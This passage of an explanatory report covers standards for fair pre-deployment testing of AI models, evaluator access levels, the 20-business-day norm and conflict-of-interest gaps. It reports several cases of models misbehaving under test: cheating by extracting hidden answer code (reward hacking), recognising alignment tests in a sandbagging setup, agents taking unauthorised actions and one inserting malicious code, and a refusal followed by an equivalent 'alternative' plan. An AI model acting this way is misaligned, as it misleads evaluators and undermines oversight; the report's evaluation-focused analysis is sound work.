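# Standards for fair pre-deployment evaluation of AI models and the limits of verifying developer compliance

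## What a pre-deployment evaluation is and what makes one fair

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its public release. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, runs many of these tests itself. Since 2023 some developers have also invited outside evaluators, including research organisations, security firms and government institutes. These evaluators try to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for its users, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering certain questions or answers, and monitoring for misuse. Most of this testing concerns severe harms that a model could contribute to, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

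OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a common reason for outside testing, which is that a developer grading its own work may find what it hopes to find ("self-confirmation"). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a similar case in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), but warned that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe. An evaluation shows a model's abilities and weaknesses at one point in time, and its value depends heavily on the test conditions.

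### From checkpoint to system card

An evaluation begins when the developer offers outside evaluators a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Training often continues during the evaluation, so they may receive several checkpoints. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. It later had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026.

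Developers and evaluators agree on terms before access begins. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require them to submit any publication for written approval and class the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI offers evaluators payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, also restricts information among its own staff, using six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

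Evaluators usually get access through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions to the model while the model stays on the developer's computers. The version of the model matters. By default, evaluators get one meant for the public. For some tests, the developer switches off the filters or supplies a helpful-only model (some evaluators call it "railfree"), which is trained to answer every request, even a harmful one. The developer may also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Evaluators want this text because it can reveal when a model underperforms on purpose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to OpenAI's own harness (the software around the model in a test) and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

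SecureBio then asks the model expert-level biology questions and gives it longer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. Its scientists also question the model freely; for GPT-5.5, three of them spent about 22 hours doing so. UK AISI also uses human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Because these studies are slow and release dates are close, UK AISI described testing in stages, where automated tests come first and a worrying or surprising result triggers manual work that can last several weeks.

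The evaluator sends its results to the developer, which checks the draft report for errors and confidential information and may strengthen its safeguards in response. The findings are then published, often in two places. The developer summarises them in its system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, risks and tests. The evaluator may also publish a fuller report. SecureBio does so where disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from "being taken out of context".

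In practice, outside checks don't always happen before release or include independent testing. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models on that test refuse over 90%. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its own experiments instead of testing the model independently, because few organisations could have repeated them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of check "confirmation" and distinguishes it from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods.

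### Who tests, and for what

Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) can complete. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. More recently, METR has studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. SecureBio covers biology, and the security firm Irregular has assessed OpenAI models.

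Government institutes test a wider range of areas and can draw on secret information about threats. UK AISI tests whether models can be misused in chemistry, biology and hacking, whether they can act without human oversight, how they affect society and how strong their safeguards are. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), by the technology outlet eWeek, reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give the institute unreleased models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply models whose safeguards have been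 reduced or removed.

Benchmark organisations and leaderboards, by contrast, exist to compare different companies' models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the organisations that maintain one test many models on it and publish the scores. Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, instead rank models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. METR or SecureBio can learn something useful from testing a single model, but a ranking is useful only if the models were tested under similar conditions.

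### Three demands in one word

"Fair" can refer to three separate demands on an evaluation. Evaluators and developers have more specific words for each.

One requirement is that the results hold for the model users get. A test version that meets this requirement is usually called "representative". The Frontier Model Forum recommends using one for open-ended tests, and SecureBio asks for versions "as close to their deployment configuration as possible". Versions with the same name can differ. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool Codex still had the July version. A test of one version is weak evidence about the other until someone shows that they behave alike.

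Safeguards are also part of what users get. A working group convened by the American nonprofit NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI distinguishes between evaluations of the underlying model, the configured system, the safeguards and the change that AI makes to human performance. NTI (2026) stresses that each type can support different conclusions, and that none directly measures biological risk. A UK AISI exercise in July 2026 shows why the separation matters. In 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and one agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so, as eWeek points out, the findings apply only partly to ordinary customers. The setup suited the test's purpose, which was to find the most the models could do.

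Fairness also requires evaluating competing developers on equal terms, so that their results are comparable. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a lack of technical standards leads evaluators to design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. The same difficulty arises across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union, describes a need for "shared ways to understand these systems".

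A fair comparison between models requires the same scoring rule as well as the same questions, because the rule can affect the result as much as the model does. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and at more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust. A fair comparison also requires evaluators to put equal effort into drawing out each model's best performance, which UK AISI calls an open problem when time is short.

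Outsiders sometimes cannot see the terms of an evaluation. The White House settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how results would be reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September. The companies may well face identical tests, but the public cannot confirm this.

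The remaining requirement is that the developer should be able to correct factual errors and protect confidential information. OpenAI describes its review of outside reports as a check for "confidentiality and factual accuracy". Such a review is legitimate because an evaluator can misconfigure a model and report a weakness it does not have, or publish details of a filter that would help an attacker. But a developer could also use the review to suppress findings, and the evaluation would then no longer be independent. Under SecureBio's rules, developers may point out confidential business information but have no authority to conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings.

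OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. It therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Evaluators also have confidential information, above all their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results.

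### Two equal scores

To see how these demands interact, suppose an evaluator gives the same 100 biology tasks to two models from competing developers, and each model solves 60. The evaluator had access to a helpful-only version of Model A for 20 working days, but had access to Model B for only five days, with its safeguards active.

Model A refused none of the tasks, and the evaluator had time to try different prompts, repair faulty tools and study the failures. Its score of 60 is therefore a fair estimate of the most that Model A can do on these tasks. The score is a poor estimate of what the public will get from Model A, because the released version will refuse some of the tasks.

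Now suppose that Model B refused 25 of the tasks, and that each refusal scored zero. Model B then solved 60 of the 75 tasks it attempted, or 80%. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, it would have solved roughly 80 of the 100 without safeguards. Without that assumption, its total could have been anywhere from 60, if it failed every refused task, to 85, if it solved them all. The total could have been higher still with better prompts, since five days left little time to find them.

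Model A's score of 60 is therefore near the highest it can reach, while Model B's 60 is closer to a lower bound on what it can do. Model B is probably the greater concern for anyone assessing what a determined attacker could extract. Its score is also a usable estimate of what an ordinary customer will get, but Model A's is not. Printing the two scores side by side in a table hides these differences and puts the more open developer at a disadvantage, because Model A might have looked less dangerous if its developer had offered less time and kept its safeguards on.

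SecureBio's results include real examples of the problem. On its molecular biology test, a GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 56.2% and refused nothing. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over half the questions but did better on those it answered, so the ranking depends on how one counts refusals. Refusals made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The version meant for launch refused outright, while the railfree version set a new record.

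Refusals are also not always easy to recognise. In every run of one planning task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint explicitly refused to help, but in many runs it then offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original request.

### Whose duty is it?

A written standard can require the evaluator to report the conditions that matter in the example. It can also set conditions for the developer, though the two kinds of duty can't be checked in the same way. SecureBio's published practices, which build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, include both. SecureBio commits to disclosing its funding and the model versions it tested, keeping control of its analysis, stating when its access was insufficient and indicating whether any redaction affects its conclusions. As the evaluator, SecureBio knows whether it has met these duties, and readers can check several of them against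 the published report.

For the evaluation to be fair, the developer should also supply a version close to the one it will release, provide a version without safety training where the test needs one, and refrain from training its models on the test questions. An evaluator can see whether it received access and for how long, but it cannot tell through an API which checkpoint is answering or what went into the training data. SecureBio is careful on this point when it presents GPT-5.6 Sol results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate".

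These duties raise the question of verifying compliance, and some of what evaluators most want to know is even harder for them to check. METR wants assurance that continued training is not simply teaching models to evade their developer's monitoring. It considers this impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation because it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

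## How evaluators write and publish their standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the standard behind SecureBio's practices, on 4 December 2025. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers have also written documents on the subject. Most of those documents set far more requirements for the evaluator than for the developer.

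### AEF-1 and its adoption

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs the forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the launch event, listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, along with a former acting director of CAISI. SecureBio helped write the standard.

Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as "a standard and checklist". The clauses are statements about a finished evaluation, such as "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", where the system provider is the developer. The checklist turns conditions into questions, for example whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can publish its answers with its findings, as METR did in its *Frontier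 Risk Report* of May 2026.

SecureBio presents key examples from the standard under five headings and explains how it meets them. Under the first, access and resources, it commits only to "request" a version without safeguards, because an evaluator cannot grant itself access. It can then tell readers what it received.

SecureBio's standards on conflicts of interest rule out funding that depends on results and any developer control over its research. SecureBio also discloses other ties that could bias its work. Under its standards on analytic autonomy, the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing.

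The fourth heading, transparent methods and results, is the most detailed. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, and the model's scores. It also gives the dates of its access and explains how any limits on access or resources probably affected its judgement of the risk. In future reports it will also identify which tests are private, shared with collaborators or public, to help readers judge how likely it is that a model had already seen the questions.

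The last heading, sensitive information, limits the fourth. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone cause harm. It uses a reference called the BioTIER refusal set, consults people in universities, civil society and government, or does both to decide what is harmful.

An evaluator takes on these duties by adopting AEF-1. The standard does not bind a developer that has not agreed to it, so it cannot by itself oblige OpenAI or Google to provide a checkpoint. Any duties they have to an evaluator come from their contracts with it or from the law.

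When a condition in its version isn't met, SecureBio discloses the shortfall in its public report. The evaluation still goes ahead, and the developer can still release the model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the first paragraph, METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal. The disclosure lets readers know to be cautious, but they can't weigh the missing evidence for themselves.

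The AI Evaluator Forum does not consider voluntary adoption enough. In September 2026 it published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. The letter cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, and its signatories want conditions of this kind "standardized, codified, and enforced".

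### Rules that evaluators add for themselves

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in several places, mostly to protect its tests. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and it plants canary strings in its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked test easier to find. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't share the solutions, and it reports only summary scores so that the developer cannot train its model to do better on particular tasks. It also forbids developers to train on any part of the tests.

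SecureBio also promises to publish errata when it finds a mistake or changes its opinion, and to keep a time-stamped changelog of its principles. SecureBio can change these principles at any time, but the changelog lets readers compare a report with the version that applied when the report was written.

Other evaluators have written principles for narrower purposes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers evaluators who work inside a company and assess models for scheming. Apollo proposes that the evaluator try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims, an approach that draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries. It calls the principles "a minimal starting point". They also address cases where a company gives its evaluators full access and then ignores what they find, a problem that a reporting rule cannot fix.

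### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The most detailed public criticism of AEF-1 concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares the standard with the policies of medical and scientific journals and finds it weaker. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they left a job there a month earlier, just finished a consulting contract or are considering an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before submission.

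Bak-Coleman describes two cases from METR's published evaluations. In the first, an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure section, which suggests that METR reported the talks although the question did not cover them. In the second, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI was credited for work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, and the completed checklist did not mention the earlier job.

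AEF-1 does contain a broader clause, under which the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A recent job at the developer seems to fall under it. But the clause lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, whereas the evaluator would have to answer a specific question. The criticism therefore holds for the checklist, and it would be easy to add a question about jobs held at the developer within a set period.

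The clause on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could in principle control the evaluator without breaching it, though the evaluator would still have to disclose any stake the competitor held. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

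Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings because it hopes to be invited back. A checklist can't remove that incentive, because even an evaluator that fills it in honestly depends on the developer for access. Any remedy has to come from the developer or from whoever pays the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding that would continue after them. It also asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations, so that none provides the only outside view, and to let evaluators speak directly to the company's board.

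### What developers write for their evaluators

Developers had begun to publish guidance before AEF-1 existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, published in August 2025, describes how the member companies arrange outside assessments. Under their safety frameworks, the companies' own teams usually measure a model's dangerous abilities first and then check the safeguards meant to contain them. Outsiders can contribute to either stage, for instance by supplying expertise that the company lacks. The practices apply "where appropriate", so the developer can decide whether to invite anyone.

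OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026 with OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Despite the word "shared", the only author named is OpenAI. The playbook draws on the company's experience with outside evaluators, and OpenAI hopes that it will inform national and international standards. It ends with a list of what an evaluation report should disclose:

- The claim that the test supports: a comparison between systems, an estimate of the most a model can do, or a finding about safeguards.
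- The content of the test, in enough detail for readers to understand which skills or failures it targets.
- The system tested, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- The budget, meaning the number of turns and attempts, the amount of text processed, the time and the cost.
- The methods of elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's best performance), and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
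- The validity checks, and how any problems they confirmed affected the score or its interpretation.

The validity checks cover several ways a score can mislead. The model may have exploited a flaw in the task (reward hacking) or refused some questions. It may have seen the answers in training or found them online during the test (contamination). It may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

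Two of OpenAI's examples show why readers need this information. Cheating inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the successes that human reviewers traced to reward hacking lowered the GPT-5.4 estimate from roughly 13 hours to about six.

The other example comes from Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo led the model to believe that if it scored highly, its developer might remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the samples without this threat. It is therefore unclear how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and readers could not have learned this from the score alone.

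The list sets a high standard for method, and an evaluator who followed it would produce a more useful report than many already published. But it omits how long the evaluator had access, who paid for the work, and whether the developer could edit or block the findings. AEF-1 covers these under its headings on access, conflicts and autonomy. OpenAI also makes its disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns" without specifying who decides when one applies.

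### Should a developer set the rules for its examiners?

A developer has an interest in how its models score, and therefore in the rules for scoring them. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing is supposed to end this, but a developer regains some of its influence if it writes the rules that outside evaluators must follow.

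In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding tool, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' systems. This suggestion invites suspicion because a rival's model might do worse in a tool designed around OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluators would ideally build a separate harness for each system and task, but considers this impractical for now.

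The usual reply is that the developer knows its systems best, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises when the harness uses compaction, a method of preserving the important parts of a long interaction. An outside evaluator that didn't know this would underestimate the model and might report it as safer than it is. Most of the playbook's advice is also to test harder, which tends to make a model look more dangerous. A company that only wanted reassuring results would be unlikely to recommend this, although a high score can also help sell a product.

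This reply supports the developer's advice on how to run its model. It gives the developer no special authority over the length of access, the evaluator's independence or the right to publish, because knowledge of the model does not settle those questions. The developer also has its most direct interest in them. A reasonable division would have developers publish technical guidance for their own systems while someone else sets the terms of the evaluation.

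Developers have nonetheless begun to set some of those terms too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also set out what it looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in testing advanced models and independence, so an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it examines. Few people would object to either requirement, but Anthropic both wrote the criteria and selects evaluators under them, and it is already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

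Evaluators have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to one another, to the AI industry and to the same charitable funders. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties weaken the assumption that a standard is impartial because evaluators wrote it. They don't show that anyone changed a finding, though, and people who can test advanced models will often have worked near the companies that build them.

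### Government guidance and reporting templates

Government institutes depend less on developers for money, which makes them natural candidates to write common rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. Its members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and later renamed it and narrowed its focus to the science of measurement. UK AISI announced the document at a meeting in Seoul and said it was for the growing number of third-party evaluators. UK AISI expects agreement among the institutes to make results easier to compare. The document is guidance, so evaluators don't have to follow it.

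*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and whose use of the model it represents. That user might be an ordinary customer, a specialist or someone with malicious aims.

Researchers have also designed templates that set out what a report should contain. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, applies to the reports that developers release with their models, and its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers can fill in a three-page form, and outsiders can use the standard to judge whether a report has enough detail to assess the tests.

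Audit Cards, by Leon Staufer and colleagues (2025), focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template has six parts: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, how it worked, what access the auditor had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. A report that followed only OpenAI's list would omit the auditor's identity, the integrity of the process, and the review.

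| Document | Author | Date | Addressed to | Main requirements | If someone falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | December 2025 | Evaluators that adopt it | Adequate access, independence, control of the analysis, open methods, care with sensitive information | Disclosure, in SecureBio's version |
| Principles and practices | SecureBio | 2026 | SecureBio itself | AEF-1, plus protection of test questions, errata and a changelog | SecureBio reports limits on access and material redactions |
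| Report on third-party assessments | Frontier Model Forum | August 2025 | Member companies | Outside assessment "where appropriate" | No penalty; it describes practice |
| Shared playbook | OpenAI | May 2026 | Outside evaluators and writers of standards | Six kinds of disclosure | No penalty; it makes recommendations |
| Best-practice document | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Shared methods of measurement | No penalty; it is guidance |
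| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | August 2025 | Developers that publish model reports | Details of chemical and biological tests | Outsiders can point out the gaps |
| Audit Cards | Staufer and colleagues | 2025 | Auditors and evaluators | Six kinds of context | Outsiders can point out the gaps |

### What a reader can check

Anyone can check whether an evaluator followed a reporting rule by reading the report. If the rule requires disclosing the budget, a reader can see whether the report states it. The reader needs no cooperation from the evaluator or the developer, and two readers using the same template should mostly agree.

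Rules on access are harder for readers to check. If a standard sets a minimum testing period, such as the 20 working days that some evaluators would like to see as the norm, the evaluator knows whether it got the time, but readers have only its statement. Rules on conduct are harder still to check from outside. A reader can confirm that a report includes a statement that the evaluator kept control of its analysis, but only the people on a phone call know whether the developer's staff pressed for a gentler conclusion. Even the evaluator may not know whether a developer has obeyed a rule such as SecureBio's ban on training with its test questions.

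A reader can sometimes learn more by comparing a report with other public records. Bak-Coleman identified the former OpenAI employee in METR's report by checking the list of credits against the researcher's own website, which was possible because METR had named its staff. Disclosure rules can therefore help expose breaches of conduct rules, provided that someone looks and the rest of the evidence is public.

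Staufer and colleagues looked at existing evaluation reports while designing Audit Cards and found that reporting varied widely. Most reports left out important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. Readers depend most on the evaluator's word for this information. If reports don't describe access, readers could be unable to distinguish an evaluation done with extensive access from one done with almost none.

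The Evaluation Cards project of June 2026 was much larger, covering 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. A project this size has to rely on what publishers disclose, because nobody could inspect the logs or interview the staff behind so many results. It can show that a score was published without its settings, but someone would have to repeat the test or see the original records to learn whether stated settings were the ones used.

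## Access to the model and time to test it

How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how long it has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate dimensions, because a developer can be generous with one and strict with another. For example, a developer might give an evaluator a model without any safeguards but only three days to test it.

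### What each form of access can reveal

The simplest test uses the product as customers will get it, with its filters, its tools and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This shows what an ordinary user can obtain and whether the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Refusals and filters make this test a poor guide to the model's underlying ability. Evaluators who must wait for the public release also face limits on how many questions they can send, and by then users already have access to any dangerous capability the evaluators find.

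An evaluator can estimate how much help an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards by testing a helpful-only model with the filters switched off. It is best to test the public version too. If the public version fails a hazardous laboratory task and the helpful-only version completes it, the safeguards caused the failure, and the evaluator should spend its effort attacking them. If both fail, either the model lacks the ability or the evaluator hasn't found the right prompt.

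The chain of thought can help show whether the model misread the task, struggled with a broken tool, or knew the answer and withheld it. Apollo relied on this kind of text to find that GPT-5.5 often suspected its alignment was being tested.

Charnock and colleagues class all the access described so far as black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the computation in between. Its main weakness is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off) can go undetected through thousands of questions.

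Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of how the model produces its answers. This may include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs dozens of attempts to get close to that figure, but with log-probabilities they can read it from one attempt. Log-probabilities reduce the number of attempts by less when the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning can differ between attempts.

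Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. A little fine-tuning may expose an ability that the model hides or refuses to use, which gives the evaluator a better estimate of the most the model can do. Fine-tuning matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune or download the model.

With white-box access, an evaluator can record a model's internal activity (its activations) and calculate how small changes would alter the output (its gradients). The evaluator can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the activity directly to bring out behaviour that no prompt produced. The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let the evaluator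 use these tools through an API or on site.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for risks that tests through an API cannot identify. The evidence for white-box methods comes largely from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying these methods on a closed model, so their benefit for closed models is a plausible extrapolation.

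Information about the model helps evaluators decide what to test and check their own work. A list of the hazardous subjects in the training data suggests which abilities the model may have picked up. The developer's own test results can help an outside team catch mistakes, because a team that scores far lower on a similar test probably has a fault in its setup. Details of the safeguards, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, help evaluators attack the weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, with details of how the filters work and where they were known to fail.

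Developers can share different amounts of detail about their internal tests. The least they can offer is a yes-or-no statement, such as whether an outside finding contradicts their own. A fuller account would cover methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where an evaluator overestimates what the model can do. False negatives are more serious, but false positives also matter to developers because they could delay a release or damage a model's reputation. METR's first time horizon for GPT-5.4, which was inflated, was a false positive. Developers therefore have their own reason to give evaluators enough time and information.

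### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels to give evaluators and developers a shorthand. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Hazardous subjects in training, system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
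| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, control over how the model selects its words, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Detailed tool and run settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

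Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that others may read the code differently. The code lists activations and gradients among what evaluation teams should receive "as appropriate", so a developer can't assume that black-box access will always be enough.

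Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests or build new ones, yet their table gives AL1 the same 20-day minimum as AL2. If the table is right, AL1 is harder to reach than the description suggests, and many real evaluations fall short of even this lowest level. They also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because companies have already offered outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. But different companies did so at different times, and no company in their examples provided the full set for one unreleased model.

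The labels don't yet have a fixed meaning either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, while the original taxonomy puts both in AL1. If an evaluator reported only that it had "AL1 access", readers wouldn't know whether it had seen the model's reasoning.

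AEF-1 has a lower minimum. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator under that standard needs at least open-ended access to question the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests.

Some participants in evaluations have less access than this. In an international exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. An evaluator who doesn't run the models can't rerun a test when its result looks wrong. Across the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues reviewed, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power and models had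 partial independence at most.

### The norm of 20 business days

Both the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) and AEF-1 use the figure of 20 business days. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The code gives 20 business days or more as an example of an appropriate period for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers the chapter addresses, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

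The text gives 20 days as an example, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement. The time a team needs depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, and the word "most" permits exceptions. A signatory that allowed three days would still have to explain why that was appropriate, which is harder when the text's example is 20.

Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent outside evaluators. A developer may do without them if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account.

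AEF-1 uses similarly cautious wording. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". That leaves the evaluator to judge how much time a modest update needs.

Evaluators need more than time, and the *Code of Practice* also calls for enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, enough staff, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. If an evaluator with 20 business days spends the first week waiting for a working connection, it has only 15 left for testing.

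### How long evaluators have had

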